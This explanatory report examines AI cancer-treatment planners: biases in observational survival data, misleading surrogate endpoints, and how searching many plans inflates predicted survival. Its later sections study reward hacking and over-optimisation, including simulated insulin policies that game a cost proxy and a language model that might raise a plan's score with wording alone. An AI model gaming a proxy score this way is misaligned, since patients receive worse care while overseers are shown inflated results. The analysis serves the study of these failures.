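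Researchers can correct for censoring by giving more weight to the patients who remain. If 80% are still under observation at a given time, each one counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 patients. In the example, the weights would again give 80%, because 64 × 1.25 = 80. Gao and colleagues use such weights, with the same censoring curve for all patients. Weights that depend on each patient's condition could do better, but only if researchers can tell from the records who was becoming too ill to attend. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that informative censoring may bias their results.

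Another problem arises when doctors decide on part of the treatment after follow-up has begun. Suppose 100 patients start radiotherapy and 20 die within four months. Doctors then give a second drug to 40 of the 80 survivors. The drug does nothing, and 30 patients in each half are alive at one year. If researchers group the patients by all the treatment they received, survival is 30 out of 40, or 75%, with the drug and 30 out of 60, or 50%, without it.

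The useless drug seems to add 25 points because all the early deaths are counted in the group that had radiotherapy alone. Nobody in the drug group could have died in the first four months, because patients had to survive that long to receive the drug. Epidemiologists call this period of guaranteed survival "immortal time".

Immortal time bias can mislead planners that choose the number of treatment cycles. In the invented glioblastoma search, extra cycles of temozolomide raised predicted survival. Patients who die early cannot complete the extra cycles, so a model trained on the number of cycles completed could predict that rise even if the extra cycles had no effect, and the search would then keep adding them.

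To avoid this, researchers need to set the time of the decision and use only what doctors knew then. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, recommend building a system around a single decision at a well-defined time. In the example, comparing the 80 patients alive at four months gives 75% survival with or without the drug. A plan with several stages requires this kind of comparison at each stage, with fewer patients left each time.

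Treatments that begin later can also distort a prediction when researchers ignore them. Doctors use QRISK3, a British model that estimates cardiovascular risk over ten years, when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers did not account for statins that people started during those ten years. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that someone may appear to be at low risk because similar people later took the drugs.

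### What causal adjustment can repair

Supporters of treatment models can reply that all this is an argument for better records and better statistics. If the hospital had recorded fitness, researchers could have compared fit patients with fit patients and frail with frail. They could then have averaged the results using each group's share of all patients:

p(alive | do(a)) = Σ p(alive | a, fitness) × p(fitness)

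For the aggressive regimen, this is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%. For the gentle regimen, it is 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 50% = 67.5%. Both figures are correct, and they come from the same patients as the misleading 72% and 57%.

The method works only under certain conditions, of which these are the main ones:

- Consistency means that a patient's recorded outcome is the one that the treatment named in the record would produce. It fails if "temozolomide" covers both full courses and courses that doctors cut short.
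- Exchangeability means that, among patients with the same recorded history, those who received different treatments would have had the same outcomes on average under the same treatment. It fails if doctors act on something that affects survival and is missing from the records.
- Positivity means that patients with each history had a real chance of receiving each treatment under comparison. Without it, the data offer no support for the comparison, and the model has to extrapolate from other kinds of patients.

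Researchers can partly check positivity by estimating each patient's probability of receiving each treatment. Gutman and colleagues advise against using the data if these probabilities do not overlap between treatment groups. They warn that overlap is likely to fail where doctors follow clear guidelines, and where a system has many treatments to choose from. Cancer planners are especially prone to this problem. Three drugs, three doses and one to twelve cycles give 108 possible plans, so the 203 patients in CLARITY's main dataset would average fewer than two per plan. Support thresholds like the one in the ovarian-cancer planner exist for this reason.

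No check on the data can establish exchangeability. Gao and colleagues prove this with two imaginary worlds. In both, half the patients receive a treatment and live, while the rest go untreated and die. The treatment saves lives in the first world but does nothing in the second, where an unrecorded factor determines both who gets it and who lives. The records are identical, but if everyone were treated, all the patients would live in the first world and only half in the second.

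Richer records make exchangeability more plausible. Gutman and colleagues add that doctors consciously weigh a limited number of factors, so researchers can ask them which ones and make sure the data include them. But each additional variable divides the patients into smaller groups, which makes positivity harder to satisfy. Measuring a factor imperfectly may also leave much of the bias in place.

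The fit-and-frail example shows how good the measurement may have to be. Suppose the hospital records fitness correctly for 90% of patients in each group, while doctors continue to act on what they see. Adjusting for the recorded fitness gives these results:

| | Aggressive regimen | Gentle regimen |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as fit | 78.9% | 74.2% |
| Recorded as frail | 52.3% | 50.9% |
| Adjusted average | 65.6% | 62.6% |
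| True survival if everyone received it | 60.0% | 67.5% |

The adjustment removes more than half the bias, but the aggressive regimen still appears better in both groups. The model would therefore recommend the wrong treatment to every patient, and the causal analysis would make that recommendation look more credible.

Gutman and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis, which calculates how far the estimated benefit could shift if an unrecorded factor of a given strength were present. If the range includes both benefit and harm, the system can withhold a recommendation. Researchers still have to judge how strong such a factor might be.

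This caution applies to Gao and colleagues' estimate that their planner's choices would add 9.6 weeks of life over three years (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 18.1 weeks). Their method combines a model of doctors' choices with a model of survival. Only one of the two has to be correct, but neither can correct for a factor missing from the records. The clinical variables lack the largest tumour diameter for 41 of the 79 patients, although the model of doctors' choices also uses the scans. The confidence interval allows for chance variation between patients, but not for hidden confounding. If such confounding had inflated the estimate by just five days, the corrected interval would include zero.

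Randomisation removes the need to guess what doctors saw. If a coin toss had assigned the regimens in the fit-and-frail example, both groups would have had about the same share of frail patients, and the records would have shown roughly 60% against 67.5% without anyone measuring fitness. Van Geloven and colleagues consider randomised trials the only source from which ordinary prediction methods can estimate survival under a chosen treatment. They note that trials are often too small and too selective for this. A trial can also compare only a few of the many plans a search might propose.

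## What a survival target leaves out

Even if the model predicted survival correctly under every plan, the planning loop would ignore a treatment's other effects. Two plans with the same one-year survival can differ in pain, nausea, the patient's ability to walk or work, days in hospital, and how much care she needs at home and from whom.

### More survivors, less good time

In the invented glioblastoma search, a plan with a predicted one-year survival of 71% passed the physician's 70% threshold, and a plan at 66% failed. Suppose both predictions are right, both treatments last six months, and all patients survive treatment, with deaths then spread evenly over the rest of the year.

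Quality-adjusted time multiplies each period of life by a weight from 0 (no better than death) to 1 (full health). Suppose the patient gives a weight of 0.5 to months on the more intensive plan, 0.7 to months on the milder one and 0.8 to months after either treatment.

| | Intensive plan | Milder plan |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at one year | 71% | 66% |
| Average months alive in the first year | 11.1 | 11.0 |
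| Quality-adjusted months during treatment | 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 |
| Quality-adjusted months after treatment | 5.13 × 0.8 = 4.1 | 4.98 × 0.8 = 4.0 |
| Quality-adjusted total | 7.1 | 8.2 |

The milder plan gives her about one more good month, but the system would reject it. Another patient might mind the intensive treatment less, and anyone who gave the months of intensive treatment a weight above 0.68 would do better on that plan.

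The table also stops at 12 months. If patients alive at that point live equally long after either plan, and that extra time is weighted at 0.8, the intensive plan catches up with the other once they live another 27 months on average.

### The horizon can reverse the ranking

The plan with the best survival can depend on when survival is measured. In another invented example, an operation kills some patients early and cures others, while a drug controls the disease for a time. Survival may then be higher with the drug at an early date and higher with the operation at a later one.

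| Alive after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 75% | 60% | 52% | 48% | 45% |
| Drug | 85% | 60% | 42% | 29% | 20% |

The treatment that maximises predicted survival depends on the time horizon. One-year survival is 10 percentage points higher with the drug, but five-year survival is 25 points higher with the operation. Restricted mean survival time also depends on the horizon. Over the first 36 months, patients live an average of 25.9 months with the drug and 25.3 with the operation, even though more of the operated patients are alive at month 36. Over five years, the average is 33.1 months with the drug and 36.9 with the operation.

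Some models cannot represent a change over time in which treatment has the better predicted survival. In the basic Cox model, a patient's risk is always the same multiple of a shared baseline risk, so one patient's survival curves under two treatments never cross. It would therefore recommend the same plan at every time horizon.

In the published planners, the developers set the horizon, at one year for Ding and colleagues and 36 months for Gao and colleagues. A physician who enters a threshold of 70% would choose the required survival probability but not the date it applies to. If the system showed the whole survival curve, the physician and patient could choose the date together. A patient who hopes to see a grandchild born in eight months may want a different plan from one who hopes for a cure. The data would still limit their choice, since three years of follow-up cannot show who is alive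 after five years.

### When a stand-in for survival is good enough

Because deaths can take years to accumulate, researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. In cancer, common surrogates are tumour shrinkage and progression-free survival, the time until the disease worsens or the patient dies. The ovarian-cancer planner's reward for becoming tumour-free is also a surrogate.

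A surrogate is valid only if a treatment's effect on it reliably predicts the treatment's effect on the real outcome. A correlation between surrogate and outcome across patients is not enough. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials* examined both relationships in 60 randomised lung-cancer trials with 15,071 patients. The individual-level correlation shows whether patients who relapse later also live longer, but a planner needs the trial-level correlation, which shows whether treatments that delay relapse more also extend life more.

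A surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another. Belin, Tan and colleagues (2020) state in *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* that researchers must validate a surrogate separately for each disease and each treatment. A small effect on a surrogate may also not lead to longer survival. *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer* analysed 18 trials in patients whose cancer had spread to only a few places. The analysis predicted a gain in overall survival only when a treatment cut the rate of progression or death by about 21% or more.

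The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a famous case of a surrogate that failed. Heart-attack survivors who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts the plausible mechanism that extra beats can develop into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. Suppressing the extra beats therefore looked like a way to save lives.

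According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), investigators first looked for a drug that suppressed extra beats in each of 2,309 patients. They found one for 1,727 patients, whom they then randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebos (3.0%). The investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

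The drugs had already suppressed extra beats in every patient in the comparison, so a system rewarded for that suppression would have counted all those prescriptions as successes. The result does not show that the drugs are harmful for everyone, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* warns against extending it from heart-attack survivors to people with other heart conditions.

### RTOG 0617: a higher dose and shorter lives

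Many oncologists expected higher radiation doses to prolong survival in lung cancer. The standard dose for stage III tumours that surgeons cannot remove has been 60 gray since the 1970s, according to *Role of Intermediate dose escalation of radiotherapy*. *Higher biologically effective dose of radiotherapy is associated with improved outcomes*, by Machtay, Bae and colleagues, had linked higher doses to better results among patients treated with chemotherapy and radiotherapy. Small trials of 74 gray had also reported a median survival of about 24 months, compared with 17 months for 60 gray in an earlier trial.

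RTOG 0617 compared the two doses directly. Between 2007 and 2011, 185 institutions in the United States and Canada randomly assigned patients to 60 or 74 gray. All received chemotherapy, and a second randomisation determined who also received the drug cetuximab. The dose comparison covered 424 patients. The table combines the trial's early survival figures, the later figures from *Long-Term Results of NRG Oncology RTOG 0617* (2019), and the patients' own reports, as analysed in *Quality of Life Analysis of a Radiation Dose-Escalation Study* (Movsas and Hu, 2016).

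| | 60 gray | 74 gray |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at one year | 80.0% | 69.8% |
| Median survival | 28.7 months | 20.3 months |
| Alive at five years | 32.1% | 23% |
| Severe inflammation of the gullet | 5.0% | 17.4% |
| Fatal adverse events | 3 | 9 |
| Clear decline in lung-cancer quality-of-life score at three months | 30% | 45% |

The cause is uncertain. Patients whose hearts received more radiation died sooner, and the trial protocol had suggested limits on heart dose without requiring them. The higher dose did not control the tumours better either. After two years, the cancer had returned or grown at the original site in 38.6% of the high-dose group and 30.7% of the standard group, a difference that may be due to chance.

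Clinicians recorded few differences in side effects between the two groups, as Movsas and Hu point out, but the patients' questionnaires showed a clear difference. A planner that learned about side effects only from clinicians' notes could therefore miss harm that patients feel. The questionnaire data are also incomplete, since only 219 of the 313 patients who completed the first questionnaire also completed the three-month one.

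RTOG 0617 supports survival as a target in one respect. A planner that correctly predicted survival would have chosen 60 gray, which was also easier on patients. The mistake was assuming that a higher dose would lengthen life.

### Optimising time without progression in lung cancer

Some lung cancers have a mutation in the EGFR gene, and several generations of drugs block the protein it produces. In *Enhancing Treatment Decisions for Advanced Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, Bozcuk, Sert and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to choose among these drugs. They collected 481 cases from 14 centres and excluded 163 for missing data or short follow-up. They could not use overall survival because many records did not document deaths, so they trained the system to keep patients free of progression for at least a year.

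The system chooses among four options: an older or newer drug, given as the first treatment or after chemotherapy. Of the 318 remaining patients, 122 met the one-year target. To balance the data, Bozcuk and colleagues created 74 artificial patients resembling those 122. The system reached an AUC of 0.80, against 0.73 for the best ordinary classifier, but its F1 score was lower (0.60 against 0.65). They used 353 of the 392 real and artificial cases for training, leaving only 39. They created the artificial patients before dividing the data, so some test cases may closely resemble training cases and inflate the scores.

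The system mostly recommended the newer drugs, but this is weak evidence in their favour because Bozcuk and colleagues had adjusted the reward points to prioritise them. The data on these drugs are also thin and inconsistent. The paper counts 58 patients on them in its list of drug names but 101 in its treatment categories. The paper does not report side effects. The system is nevertheless available as a free web application for experimental use.

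Even a perfect version would maximise progression-free survival, which is an unreliable guide to overall survival in this disease. *Correlation Between Early Endpoints and Overall Survival in Non-Small-Cell Lung Cancer* covers 81 trials and finds low-to-moderate correlations between treatments' effects on progression-free survival and their effects on overall survival. For EGFR drugs, the statistical fit was too poor to rely on. *Validating ORR and PFS as surrogate endpoints* finds "at most a modest surrogacy" between progression-free and overall survival in trials of targeted drugs and immunotherapy.

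One reason is that patients receive other treatments after their cancer progresses. In *Post‐progression survival is highly linked to overall survival*, a study of 92 patients who took EGFR drugs as their first treatment, time to progression accounted for about half the variation in length of life, and time lived after progression for about three-quarters. (The shares overlap because the two periods are related.)

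*Prognostic factors and treatment outcomes in EGFR-mutated NSCLC with malignant pleural effusion* shows how treatments can differ in time to progression without a clear difference in survival. Median time to progression was 18.9 months on third-generation drugs and 13.5 months on older ones, but median survival was 28.1 and 30.1 months respectively, which was not a statistically significant difference. Doctors chose these treatments, so confounding may explain part of the pattern.

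Sometimes a treatment both delays progression and lengthens survival. In the randomised FLAURA2 trial, adding chemotherapy to the third-generation drug osimertinib delayed progression and, as GeneOnline reports, raised median survival from 37.6 to 47.5 months. A system trained only on progression cannot distinguish a delay that lengthens survival from one that leaves it unchanged.

### An early attempt to count the burden

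In 2018, two researchers at the MIT Media Lab tried to make a planner take account of the burden of treatment. Yauney and Shah (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Derived Rewards for Chemotherapy and Clinical Trial Dosing Regimen*, simulated 50 patients with slow-growing brain tumours. Each month, for up to 30 months, their system decided whether to give temozolomide. Its reward for each decision was

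reward = (tumour diameter before − diameter after) − penalty × dose

with diameters in millimetres and a full dose counted as 1. At the end, the system received a further reward of ten times the total shrinkage. Yauney and Shah tried penalties of 0, 1 and 5. When all patients had to follow the same schedule of full doses, the results were:

| | Doses given | Average shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard schedule | 30 | 62.2% |
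| No penalty | 29 | 62.2% |
| Penalty of 1 | 9 | 54.1% |
| Penalty of 5 | 5 | 46.3% |

In the simulation, nine doses achieved most of the average tumour shrinkage that thirty did. But some individual results were bad. On the five-dose schedule, one patient's tumour grew by 6%, whereas the standard schedule would have shrunk it by 70%. When the system could give partial doses and treat each patient separately, the larger penalty reduced average shrinkage to 7%.

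In *Artificial intelligence model “learns” from patient data*, an MIT News Office article, Matheson (2018) says the system cut most doses to a quarter or a half while "maintaining the same tumor-shrinking potential". For temozolomide, shrinkage stayed the same only when there was no penalty, and the system then hardly reduced the doses. Matheson also describes the patients as having glioblastoma, a much more aggressive disease than the one in the simulation.

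Matheson quotes Shah as saying that a model whose only goal is to shrink tumours "will administer drugs irresponsibly". The penalty prevents this, but its size determines how much tumour growth the system allows to avoid a dose. Yauney and Shah chose the values after preliminary experiments, without measuring side effects or asking patients what they would accept. Their simulation had no survival outcome, so they used tumour diameter as a proxy for benefit and dose as a proxy for harm.

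### One outcome or several

Survival has advantages as a target. Death is unambiguous, and most patients want to live longer. Developers can adjust the parts of a composite score until their system looks good, which is hard to do with a count of deaths. Counting deaths also exposed the harm in CAST and RTOG 0617. But it requires complete records, which Bozcuk and colleagues did not have.

Other outcomes matter most when plans differ little in survival. Oncology Pipeline's *World Lung 2025* (2025) compares FLAURA2 with MARIPOSA, a trial of a rival drug combination, and finds their overall survival results so similar that doctors could choose between the treatments based on side effects. A planner that maximised survival alone would choose the treatment with the higher estimate, even if the gap were smaller than the model's error.

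When one plan is better on every measured outcome, as 60 gray was in the table above, nobody has to weigh one outcome against another. When outcomes conflict, a single score needs weights, for example:

score = one-year survival − a × risk of severe side effects − b × days in hospital

Researchers can use outcome data to estimate survival, side effects and hospital days, but not the weights a and b, which express how much survival a person would give up to avoid side effects and days in hospital. Suppose a plan raises survival by 5 percentage points, adds 20 days in hospital and leaves side effects unchanged. The score rises by 1 point if b is 0.2 but falls by 1 point if b is 0.3.

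A survey could measure the average weight that patients give to a day in hospital, but using that average would impose it on patients who disagree. Developers would also have to decide whether a carer's lost sleep or wages should count when choosing the patient's treatment. The designers of composite rewards for intensive care faced similar choices. In any weighted sum, a large enough gain in survival can offset any amount of toxicity, unless the system also sets a hard limit on toxicity.

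## How searching over many plans inflates predicted survival

Even if the predictor is right on average, the plan with the highest prediction usually ranks first partly because its survival was overestimated, as in the earlier example of ten equally good plans. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and choose the highest. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, traces the term to that paper.

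### The best of twenty plans

Now suppose the plans truly differ, and one patient's true one-year survival follows a bell curve across them, with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The predictor adds an independent error to each plan's survival figure, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points.

The variances add up to 9 + 25 = 34, so the predictions have a standard deviation of √34, or 5.8 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winning prediction at about 71%. Only part of that 11-point lead is real:

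shrinkage factor = 9 / (9 + 25) = 0.265

expected true survival = 60 + 0.265 × (prediction − 60)

For a prediction of 70.9%, this gives 62.9%. The same calculation for other numbers of plans gives these averages:

| Plans scored | Highest prediction | True survival on that plan | True survival on the best plan available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.9% | 61.3% | 62.5% |
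| 20 | 70.9% | 62.9% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 74.6% | 63.9% | 67.5% |
| 1,000 | 78.9% | 65.0% | 69.7% |

The search helps the patient, but by much less than predicted. Searching 100 plans instead of 20 raises predicted survival by almost four points and true survival by one.

Smith and Winkler propose shrinking every estimate towards the average before choosing. If all the errors are equally large, shrinkage corrects the inflated prediction without changing the ranking. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on their paper, explains that shrinkage can change the choice if some plans have larger errors. Suppose a familiar plan has a prediction of 66% and an error of 2 points, while an unusual one has a prediction of 71% and an error of 8 points. The shrinkage factors are 9/13 and 9/73, so the expected true figures are 64.2% for the familiar plan and 61.4% for the unusual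 one, which makes the familiar plan the better choice.

Shrinkage depends on how much plans truly differ, which nobody observes directly but statisticians can estimate from many plans together using hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Many survival models also do some shrinking during training by pulling poorly supported estimates towards the average. A predictor calibrated across all the plans in the search would need no further correction, but developers can check calibration only on plans that doctors have used.

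The table also assumes that errors are independent across a patient's plans. Some errors, such as a misreading of her scan, affect all her plans equally. If these shared errors made up 80% of the error variance, the plan with the highest predicted survival out of 20 would average 67.0% predicted survival and 64.5% true survival. The search would choose better plans and overstate their survival less than it would with independent errors, because a shared error doesn't change how the plans rank. It could still raise or lower every prediction for a patient by several percentage points.

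Errors that only some plans share cause more trouble. If the predictor overrates one drug, every plan containing that drug scores too high, and a search that works by modifying its best plan so far will produce more plans with that drug.

### When more searching does harm

With purely random errors, true survival in the table rises at every step, however slowly. Rare but very large errors can make true survival fall. Suppose 1 plan in 50 is an unusual combination that the training data don't cover. The predictor scores it at 85%, but only 40% of patients given it would survive the year. The other plans are as before.

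| Plans scored | Chance that the search includes such a plan | Average highest prediction | Average true survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60.5% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 6% | 66.1% | 60.1% |
| 10 | 18% | 71.9% | 58.3% |
| 20 | 33% | 75.6% | 55.3% |
| 100 | 87% | 83.6% | 43.2% |

This is over-optimisation. True survival peaks at about three plans and then drops, while the predictions keep improving.

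El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result of heavy optimisation depends on the tails of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak effect, where further optimisation does not help the real goal, from a strong effect, where it harms it. The strong effect is more likely when the tails are long. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that earlier formal work compares the tails of the error with those of the goal. Searching among treatments would therefore be safer if a few plans really were far better than the rest and the predictor made no very large errors.

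### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them. All four can occur in treatment planning.

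- Regressional Goodhart is the optimizer's curse. The proxy equals the goal plus an error, so choosing a high score also selects a favourable error, as with the plan that promised 71% and delivered 63%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking basketball players by height alone, and considers it the easiest form to beat because Bayesian shrinkage corrects it.
- Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leaves the range in which proxy and goal go together. A predictor trained on radiation doses of 40 to 60 gray might learn that survival rises with dose and extend the trend to 80 gray, where damage to healthy tissue could reverse it. Survival was already worse at 74 gray than at 60 in RTOG 0617.
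- Causal Goodhart occurs when proxy and goal are correlated but changing one does not change the other. Doctors tend to treat patients at home if they are fairly well, so a predictor may link home treatment with long survival. The search could then raise a frail patient's score by moving her chemotherapy out of the hospital, which would not make her any fitter.
- Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who games the proxy. A drug company that knew how the predictor weighs its training data could release the data that made its own product score well.

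A language model that writes plans and sees their scores could also produce the adversarial form, for example by finding a phrase that raises the score without changing the treatment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged the language models in its experiments too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and warned that its results might not hold for more capable models.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

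To observe over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true goal and keep it hidden from the system. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the best-known early example, used a large "gold" model to score answers in place of human judgement, and smaller models trained to imitate its judgements as proxies. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

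*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) extended such tests to other tasks, including a medical one. It counts a reward as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under a base policy, such as current practice. It defines reward hacking as a case where a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. A survival predictor that does well on past patients meets a similar standard, since those patients' outcomes reflect doctors' usual choices.

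Their medical task uses a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. The system repeatedly decides how much insulin to give a simulated patient. The true reward measures the health risk from the patient's blood sugar, but the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin. The base policy imitates a controller with clinically tuned settings. Laidlaw and colleagues trained each policy five times and reported the median true reward, where numbers closer to zero mean less risk:

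| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Optimised for the proxy, without restraint | −599.0 |
| Optimised for the proxy, with a penalty for unusual doses | −74.8 |
| Optimised for the proxy, with a penalty for unusual combinations of patient state and dose | −47.6 |
| Optimised for the true reward | −43.4 |

Optimising the proxy without restraint raised the health risk to about eight times that of the base policy. The best restrained policy achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, although its own training never used that reward.

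The penalty for unusual doses failed because small departures add up. A policy can give slightly less insulin than usual at each decision, so that every dose looks close to normal practice while the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. The penalty that worked also accounted for the states the patient reached. A reviewer who checked each dose separately could miss the same problem in a cancer plan with many cycles.

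Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the true improvement over the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)]

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards under that policy. D measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy's mix of states and actions. It is 0 if the mix stays the same, 1 if the new policy spends all its time on a representative half of what the base policy did, and 4 if it spends all its time on a representative fifth. If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain must be at least 0.5 when D is 1. When D is 4, the lower limit falls to −0.25, so the new policy could be worse than the base policy despite the same proxy gain. The formula gives no limit if the new policy enters states or takes actions that the base policy never does.

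The unrestrained policy also did worse than the base policy in the other four tasks. In a traffic simulation where the proxy was average speed, self-driving cars stopped on the slip road, which let the motorway traffic move fast but left the cars behind them waiting indefinitely.

These experiments show that optimising a proxy can cause harm even when the proxy correlates with the true reward under normal practice. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose tasks with known reward hacking and tuned the training so that it would appear. Insulin cost is also a much cruder proxy for health than predicted survival is for a cancer patient's benefit. The penalty's success depended on its strength, which they chose by looking at the true reward. The weakest version they tried scored −164.0 and the strongest −113.3, both worse than the base policy.

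Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tried a more pessimistic method in the same simulator. Their policy maximises the lowest true reward compatible with an assumed correlation between proxy and goal. In their runs, it scored −48.2, compared with −49.7 for the earlier method and −79.7 for the reference policy. Actual health risk therefore improved only slightly over the earlier method, although the worst-case score improved from −27.5 to −1.7 on a separate, standardised scale.

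The result depended heavily on the assumed correlation. Values of 0.7 to 0.9 gave true rewards between −33.3 and −51.7, but every value from 0.1 to 0.6 gave a policy worse than the reference, so distrusting the proxy too much can also harm the simulated patient. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the value when the true correlation is unknown.

Another approach is to correct the proxy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) adjusted a proxy using preferences between the behaviour of a policy trained on it and that of a reference policy. They generated these preferences from the true reward, without human judges. The repaired reward produced better policies than the reference in all four tasks, including insulin dosing. But when they optimised the repaired insulin reward for longer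 than they had during the repair, performance eventually got worse. Longer optimisation did no damage in the traffic and pandemic tasks.

### Why imperfect scores sometimes work

Many systems improve under flawed rewards, and Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain some of the reasons. They analyse policy-gradient training, which gradually makes a system more likely to produce outputs that score above its current average. In the simplest case, the push on each output is

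push = probability of the output × (its score − average score)

An error is usually harmless if the wrong score is still below the system's starting average, because training moves the system away from that output anyway. The exception is an error on the best output, which the system then fails to learn. Errors on outputs the system almost never produces also have little effect, because their low probability makes the training updates tiny.

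Some prediction errors even help training. Suppose a system proposes plan A half the time, plan B 49% of the time and plan C 1% of the time, and their true survival rates are 50%, 60% and 70%. The average is 55.1%. The push on each plan is its probability times the gap between its survival and the average, which gives 0.49 × 4.9, or 2.4, for B and 0.01 × 14.9, or 0.15, for C. Training therefore moves towards the mediocre plan B, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stall near such plans for an arbitrarily long time. If the predictor wrongly gave B 50% as well, the average would be 50.2%, and C would be the only plan with a positive push.

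This explanation applies only partly to a loop that keeps the highest-scoring plan. Errors in a bad plan's score still do no harm as long as the score stays low, and underrating a mediocre plan might keep the search from spending rounds on variations of it. But rarity protects much less against overrated plans. An overrated plan that appears in 2% of proposals barely affects policy-gradient training, while a search through 100 plans has an 87% chance of finding it, and one appearance is enough for the loop to keep it if it scores highest.

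### What makes the inflation larger or smaller

Considering more candidate plans raises the highest predicted survival faster than it raises true survival. Further rounds widen this gap more if the proposer is given the scores, because it can build on a plan whose score is already too high.

Suppose the first round scores 20 plans, as in the first table, and each later round scores 20 variations of the current best. Each variation keeps its parent's true survival and its error, then changes the true figure by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point and the error by one with a standard deviation of 2. The average results are:

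| Round | Highest prediction | True survival on that plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 63% |
| 2 | 75% | 64% |
| 3 | 79% | 65% |

Scoring 60 unrelated plans at once would have given a predicted survival of 74% and a true survival of 64%. Feedback makes the chosen plan slightly better in this example, but it also widens the gap between predicted and true survival from 10 points to 15. If the variations moved into a region where the predictor had a large systematic error, true survival could fall instead. CLARITY uses this kind of feedback.

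The inflation shrinks when true survival varies widely between plans or the predictor is accurate. If true survival varied with a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 3, the plan with the highest prediction out of 20 would have a predicted survival of 81% and a true survival of 77%. With the original spread of 3 points but a prediction error of only 2, its predicted survival would be 67% and its true survival 65%.

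Having few options helps too. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the original paper, give results for three options at different distances from each other. With errors of 5 points, they translate as follows:

| True difference between neighbouring plans | Average overstatement of the chosen plan | Chance of choosing the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 points | 33% |
| 5 points | 2.7 points | 73% |
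| 10 points | 1.0 point | 92% |
| 15 points | 0.4 points | 98% |

The 2006 paper's figure for the overstatement in the second row was less than half the corrected figure because of a simulation error.

A predictor can therefore be reliable for choosing between very different treatments but poor at choosing between similar ones. If radiotherapy truly gave the glioblastoma patient a 23-point better chance than observation, independent errors of 5 points would put the two in the wrong order less than once in a thousand comparisons. The same errors would do so 39% of the time if the choice were whether to add a cycle of chemotherapy that truly improved the chance by 2 points. Later search rounds consist mostly of small variations like the extra cycle.

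## What a physician-set threshold does to the search

In the invented glioblastoma case, the search stopped as soon as a plan reached a predicted one-year survival of 70%. Taking the first good-enough option instead of looking for the best is called satisficing. Longer searches inflate predictions more, so stopping early can protect the patient from over-optimisation, but only if the threshold is fairly easy to reach in her case.

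### Four uses of a threshold

A decision system can use a threshold in several ways, each with its own weakness. In the table, ŝ(a) is predicted one-year survival under plan a, τ is the survival threshold, T is how long the patient lives, d is a chosen duration, and p is the probability that the patient has a disease.

| Use | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Return the first plan with ŝ(a) ≥ τ | Accept the first plan predicted to reach 70% |
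| Constraint | Minimise burden(a) subject to ŝ(a) ≥ τ | Among plans predicted to reach 70%, pick the one with fewest hospital days |
| Objective | Maximise P(T > d) over plans a | Pick the plan with the best chance of more than 12 months of life |
| Trigger | Treat if p > p* | Start treatment if the chance of a recurrence is above 20% |

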